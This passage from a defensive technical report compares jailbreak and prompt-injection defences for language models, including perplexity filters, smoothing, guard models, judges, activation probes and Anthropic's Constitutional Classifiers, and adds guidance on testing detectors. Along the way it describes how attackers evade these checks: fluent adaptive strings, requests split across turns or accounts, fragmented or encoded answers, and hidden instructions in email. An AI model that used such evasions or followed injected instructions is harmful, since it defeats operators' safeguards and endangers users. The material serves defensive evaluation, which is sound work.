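A filter that scores the whole prompt can also miss a short string in a long prompt. If 180 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 4 and a 20-token string has a perplexity of 2,000, the whole prompt scores only about 7.4. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore tested two filters, one that scored the whole prompt and one that scored it in windows of ten tokens. Across five models, the windowed filter caught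 every GCG prompt and the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1%. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one harmless request in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence.

They also tried an adaptive attack that searched for strings with low perplexity. Most of these strings got past the simpler filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. Cutting the string from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average attack success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share that got past the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

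Jain and colleagues thought the filter might remain hard to evade because searching for such strings takes a lot of computation. But in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), adapted strings had much lower perplexity than natural prompts, although perplexity separated unadapted strings from natural prompts perfectly. Attackers can also avoid odd strings. The method in *LatentBreak* (2025) replaces words while keeping the prompt fluent, and it often succeeded against a perplexity filter with a ten-token window that stopped nearly all GCG and AutoDAN attacks.

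*Broken-Token* (2025) describes a related check that measures the ratio of characters to tokens. A common word such as "invoice" may be a single token of seven characters, while a garbled or encoded string usually breaks into much shorter pieces. A low ratio is therefore a sign of obfuscated text, but a fluent persona prompt should have a normal ratio.

### Altering the prompt and taking a vote

*SmoothLLM* (2023) introduced a defence that makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, a classifier labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the user receives one of the answers that match the majority label. The defence relies on the fact that inserting, swapping or overwriting a few characters usually breaks a GCG string, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains.

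If the edits break the attack in each copy with probability *α*, and the copies are independent, the chance that at least half of *N* copies are safe is:

P = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 to N

With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time when *α* = 0.8 but 0.2% of the time when *α* = 0.1. The vote therefore helps only if the edits usually break the attack, but changing a few letters in a story about a lawless character leaves the story intact. The operator must also generate ten answers to every prompt, and the edits can make answers to harmless questions worse.

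Semantic Smoothing, introduced in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), replaces the character edits with paraphrases, summaries, translations and similar rewrites, then takes a vote. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some words, has the model fill the gaps, and votes on the results. Both work best against attacks that depend on their exact wording, because a faithful paraphrase should preserve an attack that works through its meaning.

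Erase-and-check deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and flags the prompt if any version fails. If someone appends a 20-token string to a plainly harmful request, deleting up to 20 tokens will produce a version containing only the request, so the method detects the attack at least as reliably as the filter detects bare harmful requests. The original work reported certified accuracies of 92% and 99% with two different filters. The guarantee holds only if the hostile part is a removable string of limited length, which a persona prompt lacks. The method can also raise false alarms when a harmless question, such as how to kill a process on a laptop, loses its last few words.

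### An audit of six defences

Pratap and colleagues tested the perplexity filter, the three voting defences, erase-and-check and a conversation monitor. For single-message attacks they used the same 100 prompts and six open-weight models as in their undefended baseline. The study has 13,800 records, including repeats at different settings and 6,000 conversations for the monitor. The researchers predicted in writing how each defence would fail before looking at the results, which makes it less likely that they fitted their explanations to the data.

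The table shows the attack success rate for single-message prompts.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
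| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

None of the defences changed the mean by more than 2.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 had much room for improvement, since the other four models refused everything without any defence. An operator would have gained far more by changing models than by adding any of these defences.

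The perplexity score flagged none of the 3,000 records in its test at any of five thresholds, because the prompts were as fluent as ordinary text. Erase-and-check had the same average attack success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack did not depend on any part that could be removed. But the rates match to two decimal places, which could also mean that they scored a single set of answers three times. In that case, the three depths are not independent tests.

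Self-Denoised Smoothing cut Granite's attack success rate (ASR) from 56% to 28%, a drop too large to attribute to chance, but raised Phi-4's from 24% to 36%. With 30% of the words hidden, enough of a persona prompt remains for the model to reconstruct it. These rates exclude the 43 of 600 conversations in which the pipeline failed.

### Whether SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe

Pratap and colleagues highlight that Phi-4's attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, a defence that adds random typos to prompts. They report a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the defence had no effect. They suggest that the typos moved the prompts away from the wording the model had learned to refuse. This is plausible, since Shen and colleagues also raised a prompt's success rate by adding typos.

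The perplexity filter's result makes it doubtful that SmoothLLM harmed Phi-4. Phi-4's attack success rate fell from 24% to 11% with a filter that reportedly never flagged a prompt. If that 11% represents 11 successes in 100 prompts, the researchers' own test gives a p-value of about 0.016. By that test, there is stronger evidence that the inactive filter protected Phi-4 than that SmoothLLM harmed it.

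A separate token-ratio check may explain part of the fall. It filtered 803 of the 3,000 records (26.8%), which would have lowered the attack success rate if the researchers counted those records as safe. But removing that share at random would lower Phi-4's rate to about 18% and Granite's to about 41%, while the reported figures are 11% and 52%. To produce those figures on its own, the check would have had to catch a large share of the prompts that worked on Phi-4 and few of those that worked on Granite. Pratap and colleagues do not break the 803 down by model.

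The filters cannot account for the increases in the same column. Without a defence, Gemma 4 refused every prompt, but with the perplexity filter it complied in 5% of records, even though that filter can only block prompts and cannot make a model answer them. Erase-and-check, as published, also does not change the prompt that the model answers, yet DeepSeek-R1's compliance rose from 0% to 11%. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p is about 0.0006 on the same test). Something else probably differed between the runs, such as the model settings, the way the software sent the prompts or the judge's labels.

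The 14-point rise under SmoothLLM is therefore unproven, because it is about as large as changes that the defence could not have caused. The table also contains 30 comparisons with the baseline, and the researchers did not adjust their significance tests for this, so one or two results would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Running the undefended models several times would have shown how much their rates vary. If the token-ratio check does account for Phi-4's fall, the fall is not evidence of noise, but the other objections remain.

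These small differences do not affect the main result, which is that none of the defences reliably stopped ordinary public jailbreaks on the two models that needed protection. The prompts were not adapted to any defence, so an attacker who adapts them should do at least as well.

Other choices in the study limit what it shows:

- **The judge.** An 8-billion-parameter guard model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers, and three people checked a subset. The sample prompt that the researchers print ends by asking for a short reply if the model has understood. An obedient answer might contain nothing harmful, and the ASR depends on how the judge treats such replies.
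- **The definition of a token-level attack.** Pratap and colleagues' token-level class includes AutoDAN as well as PAIR, which *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* calls a prompt-level attack. Pratap and colleagues also note that Semantic Smoothing had published good results against PAIR. Paraphrasing may therefore work against some fluent attacks, even though it failed on these 100 prompts.
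- **The defences left out.** The study did not test trained guard models or filters on the model's answers.

### The conversation monitor

The monitor in the audit is meant to catch harmful requests that an attacker has split over several turns. It scores the conversation after each turn and keeps a running total:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score for turn *i*, which is positive when the turn looks more like an attack than ordinary use. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, scores of 0.5, 1 and 2 add up to 3.5 and trigger an alarm at the third turn. A request carefully split across turns might score −0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.4, so its total never exceeds 0.4.

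| Outcome | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model jailbroken | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| Model not jailbroken | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| Total | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The monitor flagged 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the conversations that Pratap and colleagues call clean. Flagged conversations were therefore slightly less likely to be successful attacks (36.9%) than unflagged ones (42.9%) or conversations overall (42.1%).

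Combining the six models could distort this comparison, because Gemma 4 had many alarms and few successful attacks while DeepSeek-R1 had the reverse. But the pattern remains after accounting for differences between the models. If alarms had been unrelated to success within each model, about 362 would have fallen on successful attacks, but only 306 did.

"Clean" is misleading here, since it means only that the model did not give in. The 6,000 conversations all appear to have been attempted attacks, so the 523 alarms are not evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users. Some may have been correct warnings about obvious attacks that the model refused anyway. If an alarm ended the conversation, some may have been attacks that the monitor stopped. If all the conversations were attacks, the monitor caught 13.8% of them, which is still a poor result.

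The monitor's original developers had reported a 93% defence success rate on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues had to choose the running total themselves because the published framework does not specify how to combine scores. They scored half the conversations with keywords and half with a language model but reported only the combined results, so the 12.1% does not show how well the better scorer works. They also ran no multi-turn test without the monitor, so the audit does not show whether the monitor lowered the ASR.

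### Where wording checks still help

A windowed perplexity filter is a reasonable defence against machine-optimised strings, especially for an operator of a local model that has not been tested against them. It works better for triggering a second check than for blocking prompts, because part numbers or a pasted error message may also look improbable. The operator should set the threshold using the application's harmless traffic.

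Keyword rules are useful for finding copied prompts, which are apparently what OpenAI's 2023 safeguard stopped. They can also find crude injections in documents, since nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few dozen templates. The researchers searched for known phrases, however, so injections in general may be more varied.

The voting defences are harder to justify. In the audit, SmoothLLM needed ten answers per prompt and Semantic Smoothing needed seven, and neither reliably helped against persona prompts. A model that refuses more reliably would probably be a better use of the school's money. If the school also installs a keyword rule, staff should treat an alert as a reason to read the conversation. Pupils could still have tried jailbreaks during a month without alerts, because a reworded prompt would probably not trigger the rule.

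## Screening prompts and answers by their meaning

A persona prompt can still work after someone rewords it, so a detector has to classify text by what it asks for. Developers have tried five main ways of doing this.

| Detector | What it reads | What the developer or operator supplies | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The prompt | A collection of known attacks | One pass through a small model, and a search |
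| Guard model | The prompt, the answer or both | Labelled examples, often many thousands | One pass through a model with anything from tens of millions to 20 billion parameters |
| Judge | Whatever text the operator gives it | Written instructions | One or more calls to a general language model |
| Answer classifier | The model's answer, with or without the prompt | Labelled answers | One pass per answer, or a score for every token |
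| Activation probe | Numbers that the protected model computes as it works | Labelled conversations | Almost nothing, but only for someone who runs the model |

### Similarity to known attacks

An embedding detector compares a prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the stored embeddings of known attacks. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common:

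cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The detector flags a prompt whose similarity to a stored attack exceeds a threshold. An operator who finds a new jailbreak in the logs can add it to the store without training anything, and the detector will probably catch close paraphrases too. But it will miss an attack built on a new idea, and it may flag the harmless fiction that Shen and colleagues found next to jailbreaks on their map.

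*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a detector that matches prompts against stored examples. It flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.6% for Meta's Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Its developers attribute these false positives to the matching, since most of the flagged prompts did not lead current models to produce anything unsafe.

A more elaborate version trains the embedding model itself and compares each prompt with a few typical points, called prototypes. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), this method beat Meta's Llama Guard 3 on all four test collections. The largest gap was on WildJailbreak, where its accuracy was 95.24%, compared with 71.24% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers fitted their detector to each collection but used Llama Guard as released, so the result is better evidence for training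 a detector on one's own traffic than for using prototypes.

### Trained guard models

A guard model learns from texts that people or other models have labelled as allowed or forbidden. *TRACE* (2026) lists 10,500 training examples for Google's ShieldGemma, 86,759 for WildGuard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard. Most guard models have a fixed list of forbidden subjects. The 20-billion-parameter GPTSafeGuard also accepts categories that the operator writes.

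Buyers need to know what a guard model detects. Llama Guard labels content as harmful or not, while *AprielGuard* (2025) describes Prompt Guard 2 as a lightweight classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections. An instruction to forward an invoice contains nothing harmful in itself, so the building firm shouldn't expect a content filter to stop it.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared fifteen guard models in a single run. The table shows how four of them performed on 4,417 English prompt injections and on the same attacks in Russian.

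| Guard model | Parameters | Recall, English | Recall, Russian | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8 billion | 85% | 87.0% | 243 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 71% | 60.3% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, small | 1 billion | 68% | 63.5% | 21 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66% | 52.9% | 86 ms |

The largest of the four had the lowest recall in both languages. These two sets contain no harmless prompts, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. Llama Guard 4 flagged 24% of harmless texts on another set in the same run, but only 0.1% in the *GuardrailAgent* test. The false-positive rate depends so heavily on which harmless texts the researchers chose that an operator can't take it from either paper. Both papers also present a rival product.

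### Guard models on text that an agent reads

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen injection detectors and two judges without proposing a defence. He took simulated office and customer-service tasks from two collections, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and ran the correct tool calls without a language model, so every output was harmless. He then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled an output as injected if it had changed.

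The next table gives results for six detectors and one judge. The first two columns show results on AgentDojo at each detector's default setting. The recall columns use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same collection. BIPIA is an older public test of indirect injection.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks this would stop | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
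|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) as judge | Not reported | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

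PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. An agent that discarded the message could not have finished the user's task.

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would have chosen PIGuard, which caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo. Liu traced this to the form of the training data. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but they had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack strings that Liu planted in τ-bench, and those only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught these strings no more often (52.1%) than the ones it had never seen (55.8%). Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent collections, had no training data in common with any of the tests, but its developers had trained it on inputs like those an agent reads.

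False-alarm rates were more consistent. A detector that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too. The recall figures are optimistic, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts he used for scoring, and his attacks were fixed in advance.

Detection rates can also vary with the kind of page. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught about 2% of attacks that appeared as pop-ups on websites. The building firm should therefore start with detectors trained on agent inputs and test them on its own mail.

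### A language model as judge

An operator can also ask a general language model whether a text is an attack. This needs no training data, and the operator can change the policy by editing the instructions. But every check requires a call to a second model, which may be as expensive to run as the one it protects.

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether a judge does better with a detailed description of jailbreak techniques. They first had 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome attack Minerva, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of the attacks succeeded. The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning, which here means feeding the conversation false premises,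 bad examples or gradually worsening requests.

They then gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful attacks. It had to name the jailbreak technique or label the conversation benign.

| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Detected with and without the taxonomy | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without it | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

Recall rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. But the researchers had refined the taxonomy on conversations from the same exercise, which probably improved the result. The test also had no harmless conversations, so a judge that called everything a jailbreak would have had 100% recall.

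GPT-5 was much worse at identifying the technique. In a separate test, it found on average 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. The technique such a judge names is therefore a poor guide for staff following up an alert.

### DoubtProbe

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge with a check that works without needing to recognise the attacker's aim. One model call breaks the prompt into labelled blocks, a second rewrites the prompt from these blocks alone, and a third compares the result with the original. If the attacker hid the aim in code or scattered it in pieces, some of the content should disappear in the rewriting. The judge reads the original prompt separately, and the system blocks the request if the prompt fails either check.

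The researchers protected Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. The table shows ASRs for three kinds of attack, with the false-positive rate in the last row.

| Test | No defence | Rewriting check alone | Judge alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 DAN prompts | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| 82 PAIR prompts | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2,600 code-based prompts | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
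| Harmless requests refused | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The rewriting check stopped nearly all the attacks hidden in code but almost none of the DAN prompts. The demands in a persona prompt are written openly, so little of the content is lost when a model rewrites the prompt.

The full system's DAN result is better than its parts can explain. Without a defence, 167 of the 390 prompts succeeded. The rewriting check stopped two of them and the judge stopped 40, so together they could stop at most 42, leaving 125 successes (32%). The reported rate of 25% corresponds to only 97. The model's answers or the checks' verdicts must have varied between runs, and the true rate may be closer to 32% than 25%.

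Adaptive attackers also did better than fixed prompts. Three automated methods succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests, all of which the same system had blocked in their plain form.

The paper's comparison with guard models deserves little weight because something in the set-up probably went wrong. It reports that Llama Guard 3 blocked 83.4% of ordinary instructions, while *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* measured false-positive rates between 1% and 8% for the same model.

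DoubtProbe added only 5% to the waiting time because it runs its checks while the protected model writes its answer. It holds the answer back until the checks finish. The operator still pays for four extra calls to a large model on every prompt. The test covered only jailbreaks that users type, not instructions hidden in documents.

### Checking the answer

An answer classifier can catch a jailbreak whose wording got past the input check, as long as the answer is readable. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that, on several sets of labelled answers, Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of the harmful ones, Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5%, WildGuard caught 72.3%, and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 82.4% on its strict setting. This paper, too, proposes a competing guard.

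In *AnchorRep* (2026), a classifier from the HarmBench project caught 80% of harmful answers but also flagged 28% of refusals as harmful. Flagging refusals would do little harm in a live application, because the user wasn't going to get an answer anyway, but in an experiment it would make attacks look more successful than they were.

Many chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, so a check on the finished text can come too late. The operator can either hold the answer back until the check finishes, which makes users wait, or use a classifier that scores the text token by token and can stop the answer midway.

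Answer classifiers are a weak defence against data theft. If the mail assistant obeys an injected instruction and sends a meeting summary to a stranger, the message contains nothing a content filter would flag as harmful.

### Probes on a model's activations

As a model processes each token, every layer computes thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

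p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

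Training a probe to stop an answer midway is difficult because the labels describe whole conversations. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared paragraph. The researchers avoided this by giving most weight to the tokens that the probe already scored as most harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual word could not trigger an alarm.

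In a test on about 7,000 attempts to obtain information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probe let through about 1.4%. That was nearly as few as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did. The two made rather different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

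Only someone with access to a model's activations can add a probe. The school could add one to a local model, but a firm that rents a model through a vendor's interface has to rely on the vendor to add it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of a system that combines most of these methods. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. The system's "constitution" is a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, allowed content includes explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content includes how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes example questions and answers for each item. These are then translated and paraphrased or wrapped in known jailbreaks.

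The researchers used these texts to train two classifiers, one that checks the prompt and one that estimates, at each token of the answer as it appears, whether the finished answer will be harmful. If a new danger emerges, developers can edit the list and generate new training data.

The paper's main results come from two versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that would work on nearly all questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No jailbreak they reported drew answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for real use.

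The second version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It lowered the attack success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also required 23.7% more computation. Outside attackers did not test this version, so the 3,000 hours of attacks are not direct evidence of how well it resists them.

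One attack on the prototype appeared to succeed because the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm. Operators should check that their software stops sending an answer once it is flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested this kind of system again and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model answer in substitutes that only someone who had seen the prompt could understand. These tricks also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks.

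The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it. To reduce computation, they added a small classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes on about 5.5%, and the decision is based on both scores. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

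| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's main figure, a fortyfold reduction in compute, compares the final system with the exchange classifier. Compared with the original design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the original design added about as much compute as the 2025 version did, the final system adds less than 1%.

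The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers also faced different questions, rewards and underlying models at different stages. None of them found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system, but experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade that preceded it.

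These classifiers cover only a few catastrophic subjects. They would not stop the school's tutor from swearing or the mail assistant from leaking an invoice. A smaller operator can still copy parts of the design, such as describing allowed content as carefully as forbidden content and running the check that takes more computation only on suspicious cases.

### Where the text does not settle the matter

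Some errors would remain even if a detector understood every sentence perfectly, because the verdict depends on facts outside the text.

Harmless role-play and harmless talk about attacks cause trouble because they resemble real attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained injection detectors that did very well on familiar data. One scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, but it flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. No threshold brought that rate below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. Extra training on harmless lookalikes nearly eliminated false alarms on similar lookalikes but left most other false alarms. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, but a school with a computer-security class should still expect complaints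 about false alarms.

Dual-use questions are harder to screen, because a nurse checking a dangerous dose and a poisoner can use the same words. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. An operator who knows the audience can sometimes decide which questions to allow. For example, a hospital's assistant can answer questions that a school's tutor should pass to a teacher.

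The conversation monitor that Pratap and colleagues audited missed most attacks spread over several turns, and an attacker can also split a harmful task across separate conversations. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call these split requests mosaic prompts. Each function in a piece of ransomware can be harmless by itself, so even a flawless judge of individual requests would approve them all. Only a record of the user's requests over time could reveal the pattern, and an attacker can keep that record incomplete by opening a second account.

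A judge can also be attacked, because it is a language model that reads the text it screens. That text can contain instructions for the judge, or a story that makes the request seem innocent. Yin and colleagues point out that the verdict then depends on the same process of interpretation that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Giving the judge no tools and using only its yes-or-no answer limits the damage, because a successful attack can then cause a wrong verdict but cannot make the judge send an email, for example.

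### One sentence in three places

Suppose the words "forward this summary to the address below" reach the building firm's mail assistant in three different ways.

| Where the sentence appears | What the employee asked | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The employee types it, followed by the accountant's address | To forward the summary | Allow it and send the summary |
| Hidden text in an email from someone posing as the roofer, followed by that person's address | When the invoice is due | Flag it as an injection |
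| An email in which the site manager asks the employee to send a client the summary of a meeting | What needs doing today | Allow it, tell the employee about the request, and send nothing |

A detector that receives only the sentence gives it the same score in every context, so it either raises two false alarms or misses the attack.

Knowing where the text came from distinguishes the first case from the other two. The two judges in Liu's test also received the user's request and had to say whether a tool's output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. That question works well for the first two cases. In the third, a judge might flag the manager's email because the employee never asked the assistant to forward anything. If the application then discards the email, the employee won't learn that the manager needs the summary.

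Extra context does not always help a detector. One of Liu's fifteen detectors, Sheltron, could take the user's request as an additional input, although its documentation does not describe this use. With the request, its recall on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and the share of harmless outputs it flagged rose from 10.6% to 26.0%.

The hidden text is a clue in the second case, but an attacker could write the sentence openly and pose as the site manager. The second and third emails might then differ only in the address. Analyzing the sentence can't show whether that address belongs to a client who should have the summary, but the firm can check this in its own records.

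### Theoretical limits on filtering

Two papers argue that some of these failures are unavoidable. Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. No filter can therefore correctly classify all the code that a model might read or write. The researchers concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory and running time. Antivirus software is still useful despite the same limit.

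The second argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a filter allows the answer "The roof is finished" and forbids some dangerous text. The user and the model could be using a code in which "The roof is finished" stands for the dangerous text. If the filter must also forbid every coded version of a forbidden text, it has to forbid this sentence and, by the same reasoning, every other sentence. Such a filter must therefore either allow every text or forbid every text.

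This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the user may hold a key unknown to the filter. Real attackers are more limited. An attacker would have to know a particular dangerous text already to devise a code that turns it into an innocent sentence. Someone who doesn't know the text needs a general cipher, whose output usually looks strange, and a filter can block what it can't read. The user must also explain the cipher to the model, and an exchange classifier sees that explanation too. Disguising answers can also make them less accurate, as the drop in Claude's science scores shows. Still, filters that see only the answer are vulnerable to disguised text, and attackers exploited this weakness in Anthropic's tests.

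*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study filters weaker than the model they protect. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long series of steps to solve, and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

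The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely assume, and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle. It also requires a model that solves the puzzle and follows the instructions it finds. The researchers prove that such a model can exist, but not that any model on sale is one. They admit that their construction may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. A second theorem gives a similar result for answer filters, even ones with more computing power than the model. It assumes a kind of harm that the filter cannot measure directly.

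Neither paper predicts how often a filter will fail, and the pupils at the school are unlikely to use time-lock puzzles. The gap in ability between a small guard and a large model is a more practical concern. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 could follow Base64 prompts that GPT-3.5 mostly could not, so a guard only as capable as GPT-3.5 might have missed requests that GPT-4 understood. The gap can widen whenever an operator upgrades the main model and keeps the old guard.

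Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot guarantee safety. Their theorem does not rule out probes, which have that access, but nobody has proved that probes can guarantee safety either. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

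## Testing a detector before relying on it

Liu's tests showed that a detector's score on a public benchmark poorly predicts its performance in another application, so an operator has to run its own test. The operator first defines the harm, then collects attacks and harmless prompts, sets the threshold on one part of the data, and measures the detector and the whole application on the rest.

### Defining the harm

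The operator first describes the event it wants to prevent, precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. For the building firm, this could be a message with a client's details reaching an address outside the firm. For the school, it could be an answer that gives a pupil usable instructions for hurting someone.

Without such a definition, a test can include harmless prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly forbidden prompts that another team had used to compare jailbreaks. Ten of them concerned political activities, and the other team had reported an ASR above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a full answer to only one of the ten would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

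The definition should also cover what the attacker can do and see. A pupil can try new wordings all evening and sees every reply, while a stranger who emails the building firm usually sees nothing unless the attack works.

### Collecting attacks by family

| Family | What to include | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Old public prompts, and new ones that staff have written, each with a request the tutor should refuse | The tutor gives the forbidden answer |
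| Injection | Instructions in emails, attachments, CVs and any other material the model reads | The model takes a step that the user did not ask for |
| Leak | Attempts to obtain the address of an invented client | The address appears in an outgoing message, a link or another user's chat |
| Multi-turn | Forbidden requests that a tester spreads over several messages | The conversation as a whole contains the forbidden answer |

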